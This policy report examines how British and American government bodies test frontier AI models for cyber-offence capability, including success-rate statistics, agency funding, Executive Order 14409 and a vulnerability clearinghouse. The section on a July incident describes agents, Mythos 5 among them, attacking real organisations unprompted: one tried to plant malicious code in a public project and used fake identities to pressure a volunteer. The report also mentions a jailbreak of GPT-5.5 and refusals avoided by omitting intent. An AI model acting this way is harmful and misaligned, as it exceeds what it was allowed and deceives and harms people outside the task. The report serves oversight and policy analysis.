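Three successes in ten attempts do not mean that Mythos Preview's true success rate was 30%. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds 20% or 50% of the time could easily produce the same result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a fraction f of n attempts, the interval contains every true success rate p for which

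|f − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The right-hand side is roughly the largest gap between the observed and true rates that luck would produce in 95% of experiments. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%.

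The two intervals overlap a great deal, so the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better. If the versions were equally good and luck alone distributed the nine successes among the 20 attempts, one version would still beat the other by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

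Small differences between companies' models call for the same caution. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. The headline was reasonable, but those two figures were weak evidence for it. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 6% to 51%, so either model could have been several times as reliable as the other. The puzzle scores were better evidence that the two were close, because they came from many more attempts. The average number of steps completed is also more informative than the number of completed attacks, since an attempt that fails at step 30 counts for more than one that fails at step 3.

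The exact success rate may matter less to an official worried about attacks, because attackers can try again. If the true rate were only 11% and attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success. At 30%, the chance would be 97%. Attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, with three successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would cost about $1,400. Against a monitored network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder, so the test's lack of alarms is an important caveat.

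### Time horizons and doubling times

To measure how fast models were improving, AISI also gave each puzzle a length, the time a human expert would need to solve it. It timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. From each model's results, AISI then estimated an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The 16 minutes is the time an expert would need, not the time the model worked. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to AISI's, not to all security work.

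In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. If a model could handle one-hour tasks, its successors a year later would handle tasks of about 2.8 hours at the slower rate and about 5.9 hours at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump, partly because the tests had become too easy. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit, so these tasks could not measure how far its ability exceeded them.

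The estimates also depend heavily on the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the institute raised the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. The trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. In May, AISI's longest task had been 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. Rapid growth is much better established than any particular doubling time. METR, an independent research organisation, used its own tests and measured a similar rate for software engineering, where horizons doubled about every 4.2 months.

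### What ministers and journalists passed on

On 15 April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". They did not mention that the simulated networks had no defenders. They also wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, which would mean eightfold growth a year. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months would mean 5.9-fold growth. Kendall and Jarvis may have rounded that estimate or had a newer one, but AISI had measured the length of tasks in one set of puzzles, which is narrower than "capabilities".

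Six days later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, described the same evaluation differently. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, told operators of essential services that AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Both descriptions have some basis in AISI's post, which reported "continued improvement" on the puzzles and "significant improvement" on the multi-step attacks. But an operator who read both letters would have struggled to tell how much more capable the new model was.

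The next day, at the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow, Jarvis mixed AISI's findings with Anthropic's. He said that Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities "in testing", and a little later that AISI had tested Mythos (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). The count was Anthropic's, and AISI had not checked it, but many listeners probably assumed that the government had checked it.

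Press coverage was also uneven. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* mentioned the controlled conditions but not the absence of defenders. Quinn reported the limitations prominently but wrongly wrote that no AI had completed expert-level tasks before. The Decoder explained the caveats in full in April. Its May article, published when the newer version completed both ranges, said only that AISI was building harder tests with active defences, so a new reader would not have learned that the existing tests had no active defences.

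These omissions mattered little for the advice in the ministers' letter. Kendall and Jarvis asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme for basic protections, and sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free warnings of possible attacks. AISI had shown that weakly defended networks were in danger, and these steps strengthen a network's defences. The missing caveats would have mattered much more to a bank deciding whether to rebuild defences that were already strong, or to a minister considering restrictions on the model.

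### The government's response

Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, published a post alongside the ministers' letter. According to The Record, he wrote that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had neglected their security, but that its ability to find flaws could ultimately be good for defenders. His agency had already worked with AISI on a guide to using AI for defence, which AISI shared in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

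Ofcom's letter had more force than the ministers' because its recipients already had legal security duties. Black told them to assess the risks from frontier models, take appropriate measures and follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice. She said Ofcom would contact them to check their progress.

In Glasgow, Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including help for small and medium-sized businesses. He also said large organisations would be asked to sign a pledge that summer to make security a board responsibility and require Cyber Essentials certification from their suppliers. He invited AI companies to help the government build systems to find and repair flaws in the country's most critical networks. These measures were meant to improve defences and did not restrict Mythos.

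Like the American warning to the banks, these measures were worth taking even if Mythos turned out to be less dangerous than it looked. Restricting one model would have delayed any danger only briefly, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well within weeks.

### Later tests and an accident

By July, four publicly available closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, NIST reported. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which its developer was about to release for anyone to download, completed it once in 10 attempts. Kimi K3 was still well behind, completing an average of 17 steps against 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and once people have downloaded a model, its developer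 cannot withdraw it.

Shortly before the Kimi K3 test, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Officials can treat that gap as a rough estimate of how long defenders have to prepare after a closed model reaches a new level. But AISI warned that the figure does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps in capability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

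On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff had given seven models a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' classifiers switched off. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

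Nobody had told the agents to do this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the model to conclude it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI acknowledged it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and promised tighter network controls and live monitoring.

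Since then, AISI has paid more attention to what models do without instructions. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In October, it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project. The April tests had measured only what Mythos Preview could do when AISI directed it to attack, so ministers could not have learned from them about the danger of models attacking without instructions.

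### Why AISI could test the model, and what it needs from developers

AISI could respond to Mythos within days because it had spent years testing models and hiring researchers. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it had earlier scores to compare with the new ones. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, along with 23 other researchers. By that May it had more than 30 technical staff and plans for an office in San Francisco.

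Running the tests is relatively cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's puzzle attempts cost about $10 each on average, although the total rises when evaluators repeat many tasks many times. It is harder to assemble a team that can build a convincing 32-step network, get the best performance from an unfamiliar model and recognise cheating in its transcripts. A government that starts hiring such people only after a developer announces a model will be too late to judge it.

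Skilled staff also need access to the models. AISI gets access to closed models through voluntary agreements with developers, as Country News noted in its report on the July incident, so developers have considerable influence over what it can learn. They let AISI switch off their classifiers, which it needs to do to measure a model's full ability, but AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. AISI also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version AISI had kept it from checking whether the final ones worked.

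AISI depends on developers for access to their next models, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. It still publicly reported both the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and Mythos 5's attack on the software project. Outsiders cannot know what it decided not to publish, but those disclosures were embarrassing enough to suggest that it was not simply protecting its partners.

The agreements are voluntary and could still end. A developer that dislikes AISI's findings can keep its next model from the institute, which would leave British officials as badly placed as the European Commission was with Mythos. In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering legal requirements. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*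 (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how confident ministers were in developers' own testing before release.

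## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, the US government's main tester of frontier models, also depends on voluntary agreements, and it has had less money and stability than its British counterpart. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. NIST lists two pre-deployment tests that the institute then ran jointly with AISI.

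In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports his complaint that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept national security as one of the centre's reasons for testing models, and told it to review foreign models too. The technical work continued under the new name.

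On 5 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives, so a change of administration can change the terms of testing even when no company withdraws. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

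### How a test runs

CAISI usually accesses an American company's model through a cloud service, as a customer would. As with AISI's tests, the developer often reduces or removes the safeguards first. In tests published in July 2026, the American models ran without system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, but kept the training that makes a model decline some requests, so their scores may slightly understate their full ability.

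CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model. It downloads the model and runs it on servers it controls. To make sure it has set the model up properly, it repeats a few of the developer's published tests and checks that the scores match.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret government information. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes. The NSA separately runs the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409.

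CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to change. NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described security improvements they made after CAISI and AISI jointly tested their systems. Other agencies can learn of the results through the taskforce, but *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the think tank IAPS, calls for a more systematic process. It proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combine CAISI's findings with classified intelligence and pass them to agencies such as CISA, which need them in time to repair flaws.

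### The assessment of GLM-5.2

On 16 June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. A month later, CAISI published its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared the model with American ones on two cyber tests.

The first test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and had up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it could. A model can earn up to 16 "flags" per flaw. It earns the first ones for reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, and later ones for reading and writing memory and finally running commands of its choice. The second test, CTF-Archive, consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from a training platform at Arizona State University.

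| Model | ExploitBench: flags captured | CTF-Archive: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors, and doubling them gives a rough 95% margin. GLM-5.2's true success rate on tasks like those in CTF-Archive is therefore probably between 34% and 45%. The standard errors for ExploitBench look too small. They match a calculation that treats each of the 16 flags, on each of 41 flaws, in each of three runs, as a separate trial: √(0.214 × 0.786 / 1,968) is about 0.9%. But a model that cannot make the engine crash is unlikely to take control of it, so a model's results on the flags for one flaw tend to be related. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is large enough to remain clear with larger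 standard errors, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may not be.

Crashes and other partial successes earn flags, so a model could reach GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% without completing a single exploit. An official could also misread that score as the share of such flaws that GLM-5.2 can exploit.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It reached this figure with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

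p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI uses the values that best fit all the results, which here include those from two older cyber tests. It scales capability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 4 and solves it 71% of the time.

The formula assumes that a model that is better at one task is better at all of them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 fit that assumption poorly. They did about equally well on the puzzles, within the margin of error, but Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits. A single capability score partly hides that ability, which had most set Mythos Preview apart in April.

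CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help attackers. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI tried the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required exploits but didn't state a malicious purpose. Attackers could therefore avoid refusals by leaving out their intentions. They could also download the model and remove its tendency to refuse, which is why CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

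CAISI's assessment did not include a simulated network, so it gives little idea of whether GLM-5.2 could carry out a long attack. The AI Security Institute also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on its cyber ranges the model only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The agreement on short tasks is good evidence of the model's ability on them, because the two organizations used different puzzles. The cyber range results suggest that CAISI would have found a gap longer than four months if it had tested whole attacks.

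Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Defenders should plan for the shorter estimate, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early.

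CAISI published both of its assessments about a month after Z.ai released the model, too late to influence the release. As a Chinese company, Z.ai would have had no duty to act on them anyway. The assessments are more useful to defenders, who can learn from them what attackers can now download.

### Did CAISI stop publishing?

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the story. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

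The centre's own publications contradict this. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 published on 17 July, a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. It also lists guidance on responding to incidents during training and evaluation, which the centre published under its latest name, CAISSI. Officials may well have ordered a pause, since the list has no new model assessments between early June and mid-July, but any pause lasted only weeks.

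All three of those assessments covered Chinese models. The list includes no report devoted to an American model since the joint tests with AISI in 2024, so the gap began long before the reported order. CAISI publishes some results for American models, but as points of comparison. For example, its scores for Mythos Preview appear in the report on GLM-5.2, three months after Anthropic's announcement.

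This makes CAISI less useful to officials who want to check an American developer's claims but cannot see CAISI's private findings. CAISI could probably publish more without breaching confidentiality, since AISI also relies on voluntary agreements and published its results for Mythos Preview within about a week. Transformer noticed a similar difference in the companies' safety documents. The documents from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and from Anthropic for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

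### Money, leadership and independence

AP reported that Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It put AISI's funding at almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

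CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But its staff have to do more than test frontier models. In March 2026, for example, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, work out how agencies should evaluate AI tools (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*).

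In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

CAISI also had no law of its own defining its duties when Transformer reported on the center in the summer. Companies did not have to submit models, and neither they nor other agencies had to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI had tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government restricted access to it in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

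In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Critics feared that the staff's informal reporting to the White House would weaken the centre's independence, but AP noted that others hoped closeness to the president would bring it more influence and money. Both groups may be right. The technical staff had too little influence in June, but readers will have less reason to trust the centre's findings if officials who favour or dislike a particular company can edit them.

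### Proposals to strengthen it

Two bills would give the centre a legal basis. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties introduced in February 2026, would also make it easier for the government to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved the other bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, in June. That bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A legal basis would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, and the stability might help it recruit.

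Others have asked for much more. Rosen and Covino recommended at least $84 million a year, which would roughly match AISI's funding. They also wanted CAISI to test the models that companies use internally, since existing agreements seem to cover only models that a company intends to release. A company may never release its most capable model, or may release it only after months of internal use. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged centre with its own high-security computers.

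Developers can withdraw from CAISI's agreements, as they can from AISI's, so more money would not make its access secure. Congress could prevent withdrawal by making testing compulsory, but companies might then share only what the law required, whereas now they often switch off safeguards for the testers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer sees some benefit in being tested. A company may value a respected government test because customers and officials trust it more than the company's own tests.

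Some members of Congress doubt that the centre belongs in the Commerce Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, and a finding that delays a profitable model would conflict with that aim. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers. But a move would disrupt a small team, and companies that cooperate with a standards body might be more guarded with a military department. CAISI can already bring in security agencies through its taskforce and classified tests, so it is not obvious that moving it would improve the testing.

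Opponents of regulation worry instead that testing will turn into licensing. Once a government laboratory routinely examines models before release, officials may start to treat its approval as a requirement. The worry has some basis, as Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, has called for companies to have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as they do with new drugs. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would give the centre $100 million and have it license private auditors. Developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its advice. That is far from licensing models, though a later Congress could easily add to it. But keeping CAISI weak offers companies little protection. In June the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a licensing law and without giving much weight to its own testers.

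### Overreaction or acquiescence

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that a government with few civilian experts will respond badly to the next dangerous model in one of two ways. Leicht and Phillips-Robins are fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Phillips-Robins advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary while the Commerce Department was running the AI Safety Institute.

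The first danger is overreaction. When a frightening capability appears and civilian agencies have no tests or standards ready, political leaders turn to the military and intelligence agencies. Those agencies know their own fields well, but they are used to secrecy and central control and have little experience regulating American companies. They could easily persuade a president that a ban is the only safe choice, especially for open-weight models. Companies and the public would find the decision hard to challenge because the evidence would be secret. Developers who expect a sudden ban might also avoid telling the government when they discover a dangerous ability in their next model.

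The second danger is acquiescence, where officials accept a risk because they have lost the means to reduce it. No one can recall an open-weight model after release, or advanced chips after a company has shipped them abroad, so the government has to decide before the danger is obvious. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think Mythos was comparatively easy to handle because Anthropic could withhold it while software makers repaired flaws, and those repairs may take only weeks. Defences against a biological threat, such as vaccines, take much longer to prepare.

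They recommend starting with voluntary reviews by CAISI, which has more AI expertise than any other part of the government and the best chance of keeping the companies' cooperation. CAISI should also develop tests for open-weight models that assume attackers will remove the safeguards. Regulators usually approve a closed model partly because its safeguards work. If they applied the same standard to open models, they might never approve one. Testing how much an open model would help attackers beyond what they can already download would give regulators a better basis for deciding.

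The events of June only partly support the warning about overreaction. The government imposed sudden restrictions and lifted them within weeks. But CAISI had already tested Anthropic's model, so the problem was more that senior officials failed to use civilian expertise than that the government lacked it. A larger centre might have been harder to ignore, but it would also have needed a recognised role in the decision.

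GLM-5.3 is closer to the second danger. CAISI measured the model's abilities well enough, but American officials had no power over its release. For a foreign open-weight model, better tests mainly help by giving hospitals, banks and water companies an earlier warning. Leicht and Phillips-Robins's proposal would help more with American open-weight models, because the government could still ask the developer to delay the release.

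## Executive Order 14409 and its classified capability test

CAISI had been testing frontier models for about two years when President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order put the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models are "covered frontier models", the most important judgement about their cyber capabilities. It also invited developers to show covered models to the government early and created a clearinghouse for software flaws.

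### The shelved draft

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had already invited the heads of leading AI companies (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He then postponed the signing, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Politico published the draft the next day. The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to that draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

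BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the draft to the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it more widely, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. An earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

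Thirty days is probably enough to run tests like AISI's, but software makers usually get 90 days to repair a reported flaw. The government can therefore learn about a model's capabilities in advance but has little time to fix anything. Defenders may still get more time, because the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long these partners can have the model before its public release, though press reports often describe the 30 days as the period before that release.

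### What the order asks for

The order's text in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models and a threshold above which a model is covered. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. It is unclear from the wording whether the director sets the threshold, rules on each model or does both. The order names NIST, CAISI's parent, as an adviser on designing the process but not on the determination, so the government's main civilian testers have no guaranteed say in whether a model is covered.

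The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. The order requires protections for the developer's secrets but sets no deadline for the government to say whether a model is covered.

The administration gave up little power by not authorising mandatory licensing in the order. According to Just Security, it could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing statute or a new one. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials took longer than 30 days.

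The order also told CISA to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Officials want to handle covered models carefully, but they may also want defenders to have them quickly. On 10 June CISA directed civilian agencies to fix flaws according to the risk they pose in practice, relying less on fixed severity scores.

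### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer's engineers notice that the model they are finishing builds working exploits far more often than its predecessor. The order cannot compel the developer to tell the government, so the developer decides whether to report the model, which version to submit, and when. The America First Policy Institute wants developers to disclose any system above the threshold, whatever its stage of development. Otherwise, a company could use such a model internally for months without entering the process.

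The developer submits Heron, and government testers give it 50 secret tasks. It solves 34, or 68%. The real number of tasks and threshold are classified. The score is a technical result that holds for the conditions the testers chose.

Whether to set the threshold at, say, 40%, 60% or 80% is a policy decision, which the order leaves to the three agencies and the NSA's director. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models but also delay more of the useful ones.

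Heron succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts, or 68%, which is above the 60% threshold, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 79%. The director could treat a model as covered if its true success rate might plausibly exceed 60%, which would include Heron, or only if the whole interval lies above 60%, which would exclude it. More tasks would narrow the interval, but the director would still have to decide how to weigh the risk of wrongly delaying some models against the risk of wrongly passing others.

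If the director designates Heron, officials can examine it for up to 30 days on agreed terms. They might find that it can shut down a controller that many water companies use. The order does not say what finding would justify a delay, and it gives nobody the power to impose one. Senior officials would have to decide whether to ask the developer for more time, and the developer could refuse.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners. The test result is a good reason to include the controller's manufacturer, but it cannot show whether water companies should get Heron before banks. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for this choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration,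 Tom's Hardware reported.

Finally, the developer decides when to release Heron to the public. The order doesn't require the developer to get approval, but the government can use other powers if it objects to the decision. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models.

### A framework that few people have read

The government began influencing releases before the framework existed. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July. Later that month Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

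Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had completed it by the 1 August deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, White House staff went through it with companies. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). But a source in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

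The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, yet the White House decided not to publish the framework either. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The answer matters most to Britain, whose AISI relies on early access.

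Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The definition excludes all open models. Chinese developers would have ignored a voluntary American process anyway, but the exclusion also applies to American open models, for which an early warning would be most useful. Fortune reported that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

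Critics on both left and right say the process is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made it in June, before the framework existed, and pointed to the restrictions on Anthropic's model and GPT-5.6. Those restrictions show that the administration was willing to pressure developers, though not that it used the order to do so. A developer may legally refuse to take part, but after June it would have to consider what else the government might do.

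The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models it covers as unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many developers have used the framework or whether it has changed any model's release.

The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The companies choose and pay these auditors, so an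 audit would be a weaker check on a developer's claims than even a secret NSA test.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The government has been more open about the clearinghouse, which it calls Gold Eagle. The order asked for it within 30 days, and the White House (2026) announced it in mid-July, saying the clearinghouse was already receiving reports. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

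Suppose an engineer uses an AI model to find the missing length check in the water companies' meter program, and reports it. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw looks real and whether someone else has already reported it. If the report qualifies, the software opens a case in VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for coordinating repairs. Analysts there can work with the program's maker before the flaw becomes public. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says that Gold Eagle adds to VINCE and does not replace it. The government also hopes to tell operators which repairs are most urgent.

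At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone can submit a report and that the programme concentrates on open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers say AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts doubted Gold Eagle could do everything in the order. Gold Eagle is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, but researchers around the world will still scan whatever they choose. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was already a bit outdated because companies had become better at filtering them. He saw more value in the government telling people about a flaw and how to respond to it.

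Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for hackers. Both problems would grow if the programme succeeded, because more reports would give the analysts more work and make the store more valuable to hackers.

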